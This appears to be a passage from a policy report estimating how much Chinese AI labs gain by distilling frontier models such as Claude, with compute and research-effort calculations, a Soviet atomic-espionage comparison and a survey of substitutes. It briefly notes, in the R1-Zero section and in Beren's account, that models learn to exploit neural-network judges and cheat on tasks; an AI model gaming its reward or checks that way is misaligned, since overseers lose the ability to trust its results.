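Still, imitation can save a student some reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its Qwen students only on R1's worked solutions, with no reinforcement learning, and the largest one reached 72.6% on AIME. It gained much of what R1 had learned through trial and error without running the trials itself. Epoch AI doubts that imitation can account for reasoning across a wide range of environments, and expects that followers will still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

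### Turning a multiple into months

A multiple becomes a length of time once it is clear what would otherwise have supplied the missing compute. If something grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of G in

12 × ln(G) / ln(g) months.

For a threefold gain, one reading of Epoch AI's "several", the answer runs from about three months to a year.

| Question | What grows | Growth per year | Months for a threefold gain |
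|---|---|---|---|
| How long would better methods take to save as much, with no extra chips? | Training efficiency | 3× or 6× | 12 or 7.4 |
| How long would that take a follower that can copy proven methods? | Efficiency when catching up | 16× to 60× | 4.8 to 3.2 |
| How long would it take to get three times the compute, with the same methods? | Compute of the largest runs | 5× | 8.2 |
| How long did the leader take to make an equal advance? | Efficiency and compute together | 15× | 4.9 |

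The estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method behind ECI. They estimated k at 0.168, the average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which they used because Meta had trained each generation at several sizes with the same recipe. Among the leading models, they found that b had risen by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability had fallen by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. They left out distilled models because a teacher's compute could distort the relationship between compute and capability.

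The estimated improvement in methods ranges from none to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, a threefold saving in compute is worth 3.4 months. With no improvement, a lab that waited for better methods would never make up the difference.

The threefold rate comes from older work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling has halved about every eight months since 2012. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold a year.

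All these estimates describe progress in general, and a follower can improve faster by copying methods that others have tested. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another forum post, argues for the rate in its title. One commenter pointed to rates of 16-fold to 26-fold in parts of the data and thought even these overstated catch-up progress, but also considered threefold too low. Rates based on benchmark scores include any gains from distillation, as does a follower's measured pace.

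The leader's yearly rate is a threefold gain in efficiency times a fivefold increase in compute, Epoch AI's estimate of the annual growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. With the newer sixfold estimate for efficiency, the combined rate is 30, and a threefold gain is worth 3.9 months. Ho and colleagues' data provide a check. On their scale, a threefold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(3), or 0.18 units. The frontier has gained 0.55 units a year, so the increase is worth 4 months.

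As with capability points, we use the leader's rate of progress to calculate the lead erased, and the follower's own rate without the outputs to calculate the time saved. If the follower's methods didn't improve and its chips only doubled each year, it would need 19 months to triple its compute. With the same methods and chips, it could instead run a three-month training job for nine months, which would add only six months. A lab would presumably take the fastest route or combine several, so the time saved on the final run is at most the time the quickest single option would take.

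The leaders have also sped up. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used under 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later said that this includes reinforcement learning. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times as much, so Anthropic has stayed at the frontier without the largest runs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). If the fifteenfold rate describes the earlier period, doubling the pace cuts the value of a threefold gain from 4.9 months to 2.4.

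By the same formula, a follower with methods as good as the leader's but a tenth of the compute for its final run would be roughly 10.2 months behind at the fifteenfold rate. A threefold saving from distillation would reduce this to 5.3 months. That falls within the 4 to 7 months that AISI has measured, but the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because Epoch AI's tenfold figure describes whole compute budgets rather than final runs, and a follower with worse methods and a larger saving from distillation could be just as far behind.

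## Research effort saved

A follower that is short of chips may also be short of experienced researchers, and a rival's outputs can spare their time too. The research saving counts the people the follower doesn't have to hire, the experiments it doesn't have to run and the dead ends it never enters. Suppose a lab would need W person-months to reach a given capability without frontier outputs. With them it needs only U, plus a further I to find out how to make the outputs help. Its net saving is

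W − U − I.

Labs don't publish these numbers. The research saving also overlaps with the compute saving, since an experiment takes both staff and chips. Adding the two would count some experiments twice.

### What each use replaces

The four uses of a stronger model that CNAS lists each replace a different job.

Generating synthetic data means inventing tasks as well as solving them. An exercise for a coding agent needs a working program, a fault in it, and a test that passes only when the agent fixes the fault. Without a stronger model, the follower's engineers would have to write such exercises, buy them, or prompt their own model and throw away more of the results. Buying is harder in China, where CNAS says the market for such exercises is underdeveloped.

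A lab that wants its model to reason at length can pay experts to write out their reasoning, or it can experiment to find which problems and rewards produce long reasoning and then run reinforcement learning until it appears. A student model can skip much of this work by imitating another model's reasoning traces, as DeepSeek's Qwen students did with R1's. Google reported one campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting its models' reasoning. Using Lambert's method, CNAS estimates this at 1 to 2.5 billion tokens, at most two fifths the size of R1's fine-tuning set.

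Data cleaning ranges from removing duplicates and junk web pages to spotting a subtle error halfway through a worked solution. Without a model to do this, a lab would write filters, train small classifiers and have people read samples. Lambert writes in Interconnects that many commercial models can do this sort of processing, although one tends to be best. Losing access to one particular teacher model should therefore do little to slow a lab's data cleaning.

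Using another lab's model to grade answers saves the most work when the answers are hard to check. CNAS points out that it takes a capable model to judge whether a student model has converted an entire codebase to another language with every feature intact, but not to confirm that 1 + 2 = 3. The alternatives are to have engineers write tests for each task, have experts write rubrics (lists of marking criteria), or train a grader. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers against rubrics, among other things. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably just experimenting, because its access was too scattered for a live reinforcement learning run.

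All four uses save work on data. A teacher's answers do little to help a follower choose an architecture, keep thousands of chips running together or build the software for reinforcement learning. The follower has to do that research itself or learn the results from others.

### Learning from a rival without its outputs

Epoch AI lists several ways research spreads between labs. Researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct rivals' methods from public information. There may also be "four minute mile" effects, in which one lab's success persuades others that something is possible and worth serious effort. All of this would continue if every follower lost access to Claude's answers, so a fair estimate of the effort distillation saves has to assume that research would still spread in these ways without it.

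Epoch AI's first example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. The team knew the broad design, but not the detailed architecture, loss functions or training innovations, which DeepMind published only on the day the team's own paper appeared. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Reproducing AlphaFold 2 was easy in one respect, because the measured protein structures needed for training were already public and only the method was missing. A lab trying to match Claude may know the method but lack the training data.

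Reasoning models spread quickly too. After OpenAI released o1, several labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute. DeepSeek's R1 is a poor example of catching up without training on a competitor's outputs, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning. Anthropic may be a better example. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented the technique within about two weeks of the announcement, which would have left very little time to collect and train on o1's answers. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was probably longer than two weeks.

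Chinese labs also learn from each other's published models. In early 2026, AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reported unverified talk from Beijing that, at some labs, months of experiments could still give worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next open-weight release. If that is right, DeepSeek's decision to publish its models saves those labs a great deal of pre-training research.

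Epoch AI doubts that research spillovers between labs could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the rival moved on. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so neither spillovers nor distillation has spared them most of the research.

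### The cost of using a teacher

A follower has to spend some of the staff time that distillation saves on making the teacher's answers useful. Lambert notes in Interconnects that subtle interactions within the data make the results unpredictable and can leave the student worse. The follower has to try different mixtures of data, train a model on each and compare them. Lambert expects that Chinese labs are doing much of their innovating in this work, because they have few chips and a strong reason to get the most out of other companies' models.

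For example, a data team might need 120 person-months to build a collection of coding tasks. Gathering a rival's answers instead takes 10, and finding a mixture that improves the student takes 50, so the lab saves 60. If no mixture helps, the lab has spent 60 person-months and still needs another 120 to build the collection.

Part of this work has to be done only once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. Collecting answers from a new teacher model had evidently become routine, but MiniMax would still have needed training runs to learn whether those answers helped.

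### Effort and time in the Soviet bomb project

Soviet atomic espionage is a well-documented case of a follower saving research effort. Spies inside the wartime Manhattan Project sent Moscow detailed accounts of the American-led work on the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), congressional staff estimated that four men, Klaus Fuchs, Bruno Pontecorvo, David Greenglass and Allan Nunn May, had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

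Unlike most people who now make claims about distillation, the staff described their counterfactual. They wrote that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, its project would probably have been at least 18 months further ahead. But this estimates the time the United States would have saved, with its uranium and undamaged industry, rather than the time the Soviets saved. The staff's list of spies was also doubtful. They acknowledged that Pontecorvo might have passed on no information before he fled east in 1950, a year after the Soviet test, and they left out Theodore Hall, another spy at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

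Their best example of saved effort concerned enriched uranium. The United States had built three plants, each using a different process, and gaseous diffusion proved far superior. Fuchs had worked on it, so the Soviets could avoid the "costly false leads". But in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian says that the Soviet Union pursued every path, as the Americans had, and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, used plutonium, so any research Fuchs saved on enrichment can't have brought that test forward.

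His information about plutonium probably did save research effort. Soviet physicists had no samples to measure, and Holloway says that spontaneous fission, in which plutonium atoms split without being struck by a neutron, was totally new to them. Without the warning, they might have discovered it only after running their first reactor, and been left with a bomb design that wouldn't work. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote that intelligence had let them bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Holloway believes the stolen secrets cut months or even years from the Soviet programme.

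But the Soviets also needed uranium, and in August 1945 they still didn't know where to get enough of it. Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb project, explained in The New York Review of Books that even with the British findings, the Soviets couldn't have obtained enough for a wartime graphite reactor like the one in Chicago. A Soviet mission sent to Germany in May 1945 found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town there. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Kurchatov reckoned this find alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb by 1947, but production problems, including a reactor that had to close for a year, helped delay it until 1949.

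The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the demands of the civilian economy slowed the Soviets most. He allows that knowledge mattered too, since Stalin could force miners and factories to work faster but couldn't speed up the physics by terror. Alex Wellerstein, in *Why spy?* (2015), doubts that anyone can put a figure on the time or effort saved, because the Soviets also redid the work independently and most of the labour lay in producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Mark Kramer of Harvard, by contrast, argues in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that espionage steered Soviet scientists away from false leads and helped them more than they would admit.

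The Soviets also learned a good deal without spies. According to a CIA history, they gained from published information, captured German scientists, and the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work. Estimates of how much espionage helped have to subtract these gains, just as estimates of how much distillation helped have to subtract gains from published papers and staff moves.

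The historians' accounts indicate that espionage saved the Soviets research effort and probably some time, but much of that effort was not on the project's critical path, and the supply of uranium and plutonium set much of the pace. Distillation differs in a way that strengthens the accusers' case. Fuchs's reports supplied only information, but a rival's answers are also raw material, like the German uranium oxide, because a lab can train on them directly. They would save the most time at a lab where a shortage of data was holding up all other work.

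### Whether the saving lasts

Two identical labs might each need eight months to build a data operation, with no release possible until the data is ready. If one builds the operation now and the other distils instead, the second can release its model eight months earlier. When access to the teacher ends, the second lab has to build the operation too. If that still takes eight months, the labs are level again, and distillation has only postponed the work. If the distilled model can write some of the data, the job might take five months and leave the second lab three months ahead. But if the tasks have become harder and its staff have no practice in making them, the job might take eleven months, which would put it three months behind.

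Part of the saving lasts, because a student model keeps what it has learned after losing access to its teacher. CNAS expects Chinese labs to retain gains from each generation of American models just as AI begins to speed up AI research, and notes that MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. A distilled model that writes data or runs experiments for its successor would keep saving effort after access to the teacher ended. Experience in building data is harder to gain through distillation. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS cites as evidence that they depend on distillation.

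A follower that copies can still learn to work alone. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an account of the "classical Super", an American idea for a hydrogen bomb. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviets set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs and showed the intelligence to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov belonged to the other, and the Soviets tested his layered design first, in 1953. The classical Super never worked in either country. The groups also had different members, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the intelligence, but Soviet physicists could clearly do original work after copying the first bomb. They had redone the American calculations, which took some of the effort that espionage might have saved but gave them practice they could use later.

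Some Chinese labs are also doing such work while they distil. AI Proem notes that Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes large-scale generation of training data for agents, followed by reinforcement learning, and that Z.ai built its own software to speed up reinforcement learning for GLM-5. According to the same unverified talk, labs also buy labelled data once an American customer's exclusive rights expire. Lambert rates the Chinese labs' reinforcement learning systems as excellent. If access ended, these labs would lose a source of good data but keep the staff and software they need to make more. A lab that had relied on Claude for its tasks, solutions and grades would first have to hire staff.

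## What the follower could have used instead

If a Chinese lab lost access to every closed model, it would still need data to post-train its next model. It could use open-weight models, text written by people, its own model's attempts, or records of what its users do. The share of the lead that distillation erased depends on how good the best of these alternatives would have been. That depends in turn on what each one costs, how late it becomes available, and how much of the lost capability it restores.

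### Open-weight teachers

The closest replacement for a closed model is an open-weight one. The follower downloads the weights, runs the model and trains on its answers, much as it would with Claude's. The follower can also read all of the open model's reasoning, which American companies tend to hide in their own models, so in that respect the open model is the better teacher.

How much a student loses by learning from an open model instead of a closed one depends partly on how far the open model trails at the skill in question. The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists scores for four Chinese open-weight models (Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and three closed American ones (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro). This table shows the best score from each group.

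| Test | What the model has to do | Best Chinese open-weight model | Best closed American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very hard expert questions | 40.1% | 53.3% |
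| SWE-Bench Pro | Long changes to real software projects | 62.1% | 80.0% |

A lab that wanted worked solutions to school-competition problems would have lost almost nothing by asking GLM-5.2 instead of Fable 5. It would have lost a good deal on long programming work, where Fable 5 was well ahead of both GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, only 2.5 points above GLM-5.2, so a lab that had been distilling GPT could have switched to GLM-5.2 with little loss.

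A model's own score is only a rough guide to how well it teaches. Results from labs that have trained on the outputs of open-weight models are more direct evidence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used about 2.25 million examples to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, wrote the reasoning in most of the examples. The trained model scored 78.1% on AIME 2025, against 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, but did worse on GPQA, with 57.5% against 67.3%.

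Further fine-tuning on Qwen 3's reasoning then made Olmo worse. The team got more out of the same teacher by pairing each of its answers with a bad one from a tiny Qwen model and training Olmo to prefer the good one. In the 7-billion-parameter version, this step raised the AIME 2025 score from 57.6% to 62.7%, and reinforcement learning took it to 64.6%. A student that has nearly caught up with its teacher has little left to copy from it, but would still have something to learn from a closed model well ahead of both.

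Results from small students show how much the subject matters. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter student of an updated R1 scored 86% on AIME 2024, matching Qwen3-235B, which took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. A ratio that large can hardly include the student's own pre-training, let alone the teacher's, so it greatly overstates how much compute a lab would save. The score is still impressive, and the teacher was free to use.

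Results on agent tasks look different. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) reports that training on an open model's records of software repairs raised Qwen3-32B's score from 5.8% to 21.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults from real projects. Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8%. Qwen3-32B's size and age limit how much it could gain from any teacher, so the result doesn't show that a closed teacher would have raised its score much further.

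Inkling is a better guide to what a serious lab can do with an open teacher. Thinking Machines pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. The company says this fine-tuning took a small fraction of the compute, and that most of it went to the reinforcement learning that followed, with over 30 million attempts. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* dates that model to January 2026, so it was about six months old when Inkling appeared. Inkling still scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro (54.3% to 50.7%) and Terminal-Bench (63.8% to 51.3%), and about the same on GPQA. Interconnected writes that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher. That may be roughly right for imitation alone, but Inkling did most of its learning after the imitation stage.

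The main cost of an open teacher is chips, because the follower has to run the model on its own or rented machines. Olmo 3's training took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or about 1.4 million GPU hours. By Lambert's account, his institute also used millions of GPU hours on synthetic data. That expense would be a greater burden for a follower short of chips than for an American one.

Open teacher models are also less useful to the lab that leads the open-weight field. When Moonshot was finishing Kimi K3, other labs' best open models were weaker overall. Moonshot could still have learned from Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but only in subjects where Z.ai was ahead. A lab further back would have several stronger open models to learn from, so in some subjects it would lose little without access to Claude.

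### Where the open teachers got their skills

The strongest objection to counting open-weight models as substitutes is that some of them may owe part of their ability to closed models. This is hard to sort out for Kimi K2.5. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* describes the model as Moonshot's earlier Kimi-K2-Base with further pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens. AI Proem reported an unverified claim, heard in Beijing, that K2.5's foundations go back to DeepSeek V3. According to the European index, no training data has been published for K2.5. In February, a month after the model's release, Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude.

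If any of Claude's answers went into K2.5, then some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 came indirectly from Claude. Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes the same path, from American frontier models through alleged extraction to Chinese open weights and then to lawful Western post-training. Sequoia is a venture capital firm that wants American labs to sell training rights to Western companies, so this account supports its case, but each step is plausible. Olmo 3 has a similar history. It learned from DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning. The Olmo 3 team also made a small direct use of a closed model, filtering its code examples with test cases written by GPT-4.1.

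Sequoia adds that distillation accounts for a meaningful share of the Chinese models' advantage over American open models, even if it accounts for a smaller share of their total ability. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, scored 46.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, nearly 16 points below GLM-5.2. Distillation doesn't explain the whole gap, because Chinese labs have also put more effort into strong open models for coding. But if some of the gap came from Claude, GLM-5.2 would be a weaker teacher if no follower had Claude's answers. This is why the all-labs baseline gives a different result from the one-lab baseline, which leaves GLM-5.2 unchanged.

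### Human-written data

Labs bought answers from people before they could buy them from a model, and American labs still do. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields to solve tasks and write down their reasoning. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that this makes the two countries' methods more alike than the accusers allow, since Western labs distil from humans and Chinese labs distil from Western labs and from each other.

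On this view, a Chinese lab without Claude could pay Chinese experts instead. Beren says China has plenty of them and thinks it could quickly build the industry to employ them if it had to. Labs, including Zyphra, prefer to distil because models are far cheaper and people are slow and troublesome to manage.

Reported prices for labelled data are high for a dataset but modest for a lab. AI Proem repeats an off-the-record account in which an American lab pays about $10 million for a premium set, which the vendor can't resell for one or two months. Chinese labs such as Zhipu and MiniMax reportedly then buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025. One premium set at full price would equal 7% of that, and a resold portion about 1%. A lab would need sets for many subjects, and ten would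 equal 70% of that budget at full price, or 7% to 14% as resold portions.

Some of the people AI Proem spoke to said bought data works better than distillation because expert labels carry more information than another model's answers. They also described a combined method, in which a lab distils the frontier model that learned from the $10 million set, then buys a narrower labelled set to fill in the rest. The goal is 80% to 90% of the capability for a tenth to a fifth of the money. That goal is unverified, and because one of the method's two steps is distillation, it can't be used to estimate what a lab would recover from human data alone.

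A lab that buys on the resale market also has to wait one or two months for exclusivity to end, and negotiating a price and training add to that delay. The large vendors are American, so the US government could block these sales along with access to Claude.

The domestic alternative looks weak for now. CNAS considers China's industry for expert data and training environments underdeveloped, and Interconnected heard the same on its tour of Chinese labs. One research team had tried local data vendors and considered it a waste of time and resources because the quality was so poor. But Interconnected also considers the problem easy to solve, at least compared with building chip-making machines, because selling data has low margins and low barriers to entry and will grow wherever there is demand.

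Both sides agree that China lacks this industry today, but they disagree about how long it would take to appear, and neither has evidence on that. The shortage of vendors might mean that Chinese labs can't get good expert data, or that few have tried to buy it because Claude's answers were cheaper. An estimate of a cut-off's short-run effect should lean towards CNAS, because a lab can't hire and vet thousands of specialists in a few weeks. Over two or three years, Beren's case looks stronger.

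Human-written data does not have to be new, either. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose training tasks in mathematics and science came from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and data vendors. Software extracted questions, matched them to answers that could be in an appendix hundreds of pages away, and turned proofs and multiple-choice questions into problems with one checkable answer. The result was over 5 million problems, plus 160,000 programming problems with tests. The data supplies questions and answers but no worked reasoning, which the model has to find by itself.

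Microsoft used language models throughout this pipeline to select, rewrite and grade data. CNAS counts using a rival's model to clean and grade data as distillation, so a lab could avoid training on a rival's text and still depend on the rival's model for this work. A follower that copied the method without closed models would need its own model, or an open one, for these steps.

### The follower's own attempts

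A model can also learn to reason from its own attempts, with no teacher. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using mathematics, programming and logic problems. The instructions asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, each inside its own tags. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. DeepSeek did not use neural networks as judges because models learn to exploit them.

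For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training strengthened or weakened each attempt according to its advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving format aside, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempts.

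R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and took the most common answer. As training went on, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions, where no program can check the answer. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning began. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. The small amount of worked reasoning improved the product for users, but R1-Zero had learned the mathematics without it.

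### When a model cannot get started

The method fails when all 16 attempts are wrong. Every attempt then has the same reward, the formula gives no advantage to any of them, and the model learns nothing from that question. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

If a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 93%. That falls to 15% if the chance per attempt is 1%, and to less than 2% if it is 0.1%. R1-Zero started out solving about one AIME problem in six, so it had plenty of correct solutions to learn from.

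Long agent tasks are harder to start on. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, but a 200-step task only about once in 28,000 attempts. If a teacher's examples raised its reliability to 98% a step, it would finish the 200-step task about once in 57 attempts, or about 500 times as often. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so the true figures are less extreme, but this effect is the main reason frontier outputs are worth more for long agent work than for school mathematics.

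Beren accepts that reinforcement learning needs some initial success but says this is rarely the bottleneck. In Beren's account, labs have more trouble finding varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, dealing with unreliable checkers, and keeping a large training system stable. A teacher's answers help with none of these. In the worst case, a lab can have its model write many solutions, fine-tune it on those that pass the check, and repeat, which works but wastes compute.

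### A 2026 model with no outside teacher

The best recent test of Beren's argument is MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft released in June 2026. Microsoft AI pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text, tried to remove AI-generated pages, and began reinforcement learning from a version that had not trained on reasoning traces. The company kept only problems that the model solved in between 10% and 80% of its attempts, so that each problem produced both successes and failures to learn from. It limited attempts to 8,000 tokens at first and raised the limit in stages to 128,000.

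The team used the model as its own teacher during training. Small numerical errors sometimes built up until a run collapsed. The engineers then fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on about a million successful attempts from that run and continued from there. They did the same whenever a better pre-trained model became available. Microsoft therefore had to train a model to reason from scratch only once. A follower that had done the same would no longer need an outside teacher to start its next model.

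MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Microsoft, the SWE-Bench Pro score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old at the time. CNAS has argued that distillation can target skills, such as software engineering, "that cannot be replicated from public data". Microsoft came close to replicating these skills at their February level, using public and licensed data and training environments built from real code repositories.

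Inkling began post-training on data from Kimi K2.5, while MAI-Thinking-1, released a month earlier, had no outside teacher. The two were not designed as a comparison, but each was its developer's first reasoning model and has about a trillion parameters, with 41 billion active in Inkling and 35 billion in MAI-Thinking-1.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1, no outside teacher | Inkling, open-weight teachers | Claude Fable 5 |
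|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.5% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8% | 54.3% | 80.0% |

Inkling also had 50% more pre-training tokens, though some were images, audio and video. The open teachers therefore probably added at most a few points to its final scores, but they may still have saved months of work, which the scores don't measure. Microsoft AI concedes that imitated intelligence is "faster to acquire", although it argues that models trained this way are less robust in long runs of reinforcement learning.

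Both developers report that scores rose log-linearly during reinforcement learning, meaning that each tenfold increase in training added about the same number of points. This helps explain how a teacher can improve a model a great deal while saving little compute. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps, and a teacher's examples bring the student to the point it would otherwise have reached after 1,000. Counting from the first step, those 1,000 steps cover three of the run's four tenfold increases, so the teacher would supply about three quarters of the gain. It would save less than a tenth of the compute, because the skipped steps are a tenth of the total and early attempts are shorter than later ones.

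That calculation assumes that the model could have started learning the skill by itself and that the head start leaves the rest of the run unchanged. CNAS and Microsoft would both dispute the second assumption, in opposite directions.

Beren doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its training text, since they are now all over the internet. This matters only under the strictest meaning of "without distillation", in which nobody had ever posted a closed model's answers online. A Chinese lab that lost its Claude accounts could still train on the same web pages. A more serious objection is that Microsoft trained the base model on 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, which American export controls are meant to keep from Chinese labs. When a model learns from its own attempts, the lab has to use compute to generate each one, so a follower with fewer chips would take longer to reach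 the same point.

### Data from the follower's users

Companies with popular products can also train models on data from how people use those products. Users' questions show which tasks matter, their corrections show which answers failed, and records of people at work can serve as demonstrations.

For this reason, Interconnected thinks independent labs need distillation most. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three labs Anthropic accused in February, are all independent. Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance's Seed, Tencent's Hunyuan and Xiaomi's MiMo belong to groups whose other businesses can supply usage data, as YouTube does for Google's Gemini.

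Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of a larger campaign than those of the three independent labs combined. If the accusation is right, Alibaba still wanted Claude's answers despite having users' data. The data might still have reduced its need for them, because even a company with a good substitute will buy a better product while it is cheap.

The data also has to suit the skill. Records of people watching videos or buying phones teach a model little about repairing software, and a company won't collect many examples of programming if few programmers use its assistant.

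Olmo 3's developers measured something close to this. They trained one model on a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples, mostly mathematics, science and code, and another on the same mix plus examples from WildChat and OpenAssistant, two public collections of conversations with AI assistants. Adding the conversations raised the score on a test of following instructions from 35.7% to 48.8%, and on a chat test from 19.0% to 38.5%. The mathematics score stayed at about 74%, and one of the two programming scores fell. This suggests that user data helps a model talk to people but does little for hard technical skills. However, an open-weight model wrote the answers, so the experiment measures the value of people's questions more than the value of everything a company might know about its users.

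Independent labs can also use this source. For R1, DeepSeek trained a model to score answers for helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers to questions from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. It used its own model, DeepSeek-V3, to choose the better answer in each pair.

### What is left after the best substitute

No single substitute does everything that a closed model's outputs do, and none has a full set of measurements.

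| Substitute | Main cost | Delay | Evidence on the gain recovered | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight teachers | Chips to run the teacher | The teacher's own lag behind the frontier, about four months on average in early 2026 | Nearly all of it in competition mathematics, less in long agent work | The teacher may have learned from closed models |
| Human-written data | Reportedly $10 million for a new premium set, $1–2 million for part of an old one | One or two months for resold data, longer to build an industry | No direct measurement | China's vendors are few and, by one lab's account, poor |
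| The follower's own attempts | Compute for every attempt | Greatest for a lab's first reasoning model | MAI-Thinking-1 scored within three points of Inkling on the two tests above | Learning can't start on tasks that the model never solves |
| Users' data | A product that many people use | Time to win the users | Better chat and instruction-following, no gain in mathematics | Alibaba has the users and, Anthropic says, distilled Claude anyway |

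A real lab would combine them, as Thinking Machines did when it followed an open teacher's examples with reinforcement learning on a mixture of synthetic and human-created tasks. The value of frontier outputs for a given skill is then

gain with frontier outputs − gain with the best available mix of substitutes.

In competition mathematics, distilling the leader's model saves a follower almost no time over the alternatives, because the best free model it could learn from scores about 99% and its own model can also learn from its own attempts. Distillation saves more time on long agent tasks, where the free models are weaker, the follower's model succeeds too rarely to learn quickly by itself, and experts need a long time to write demonstrations.

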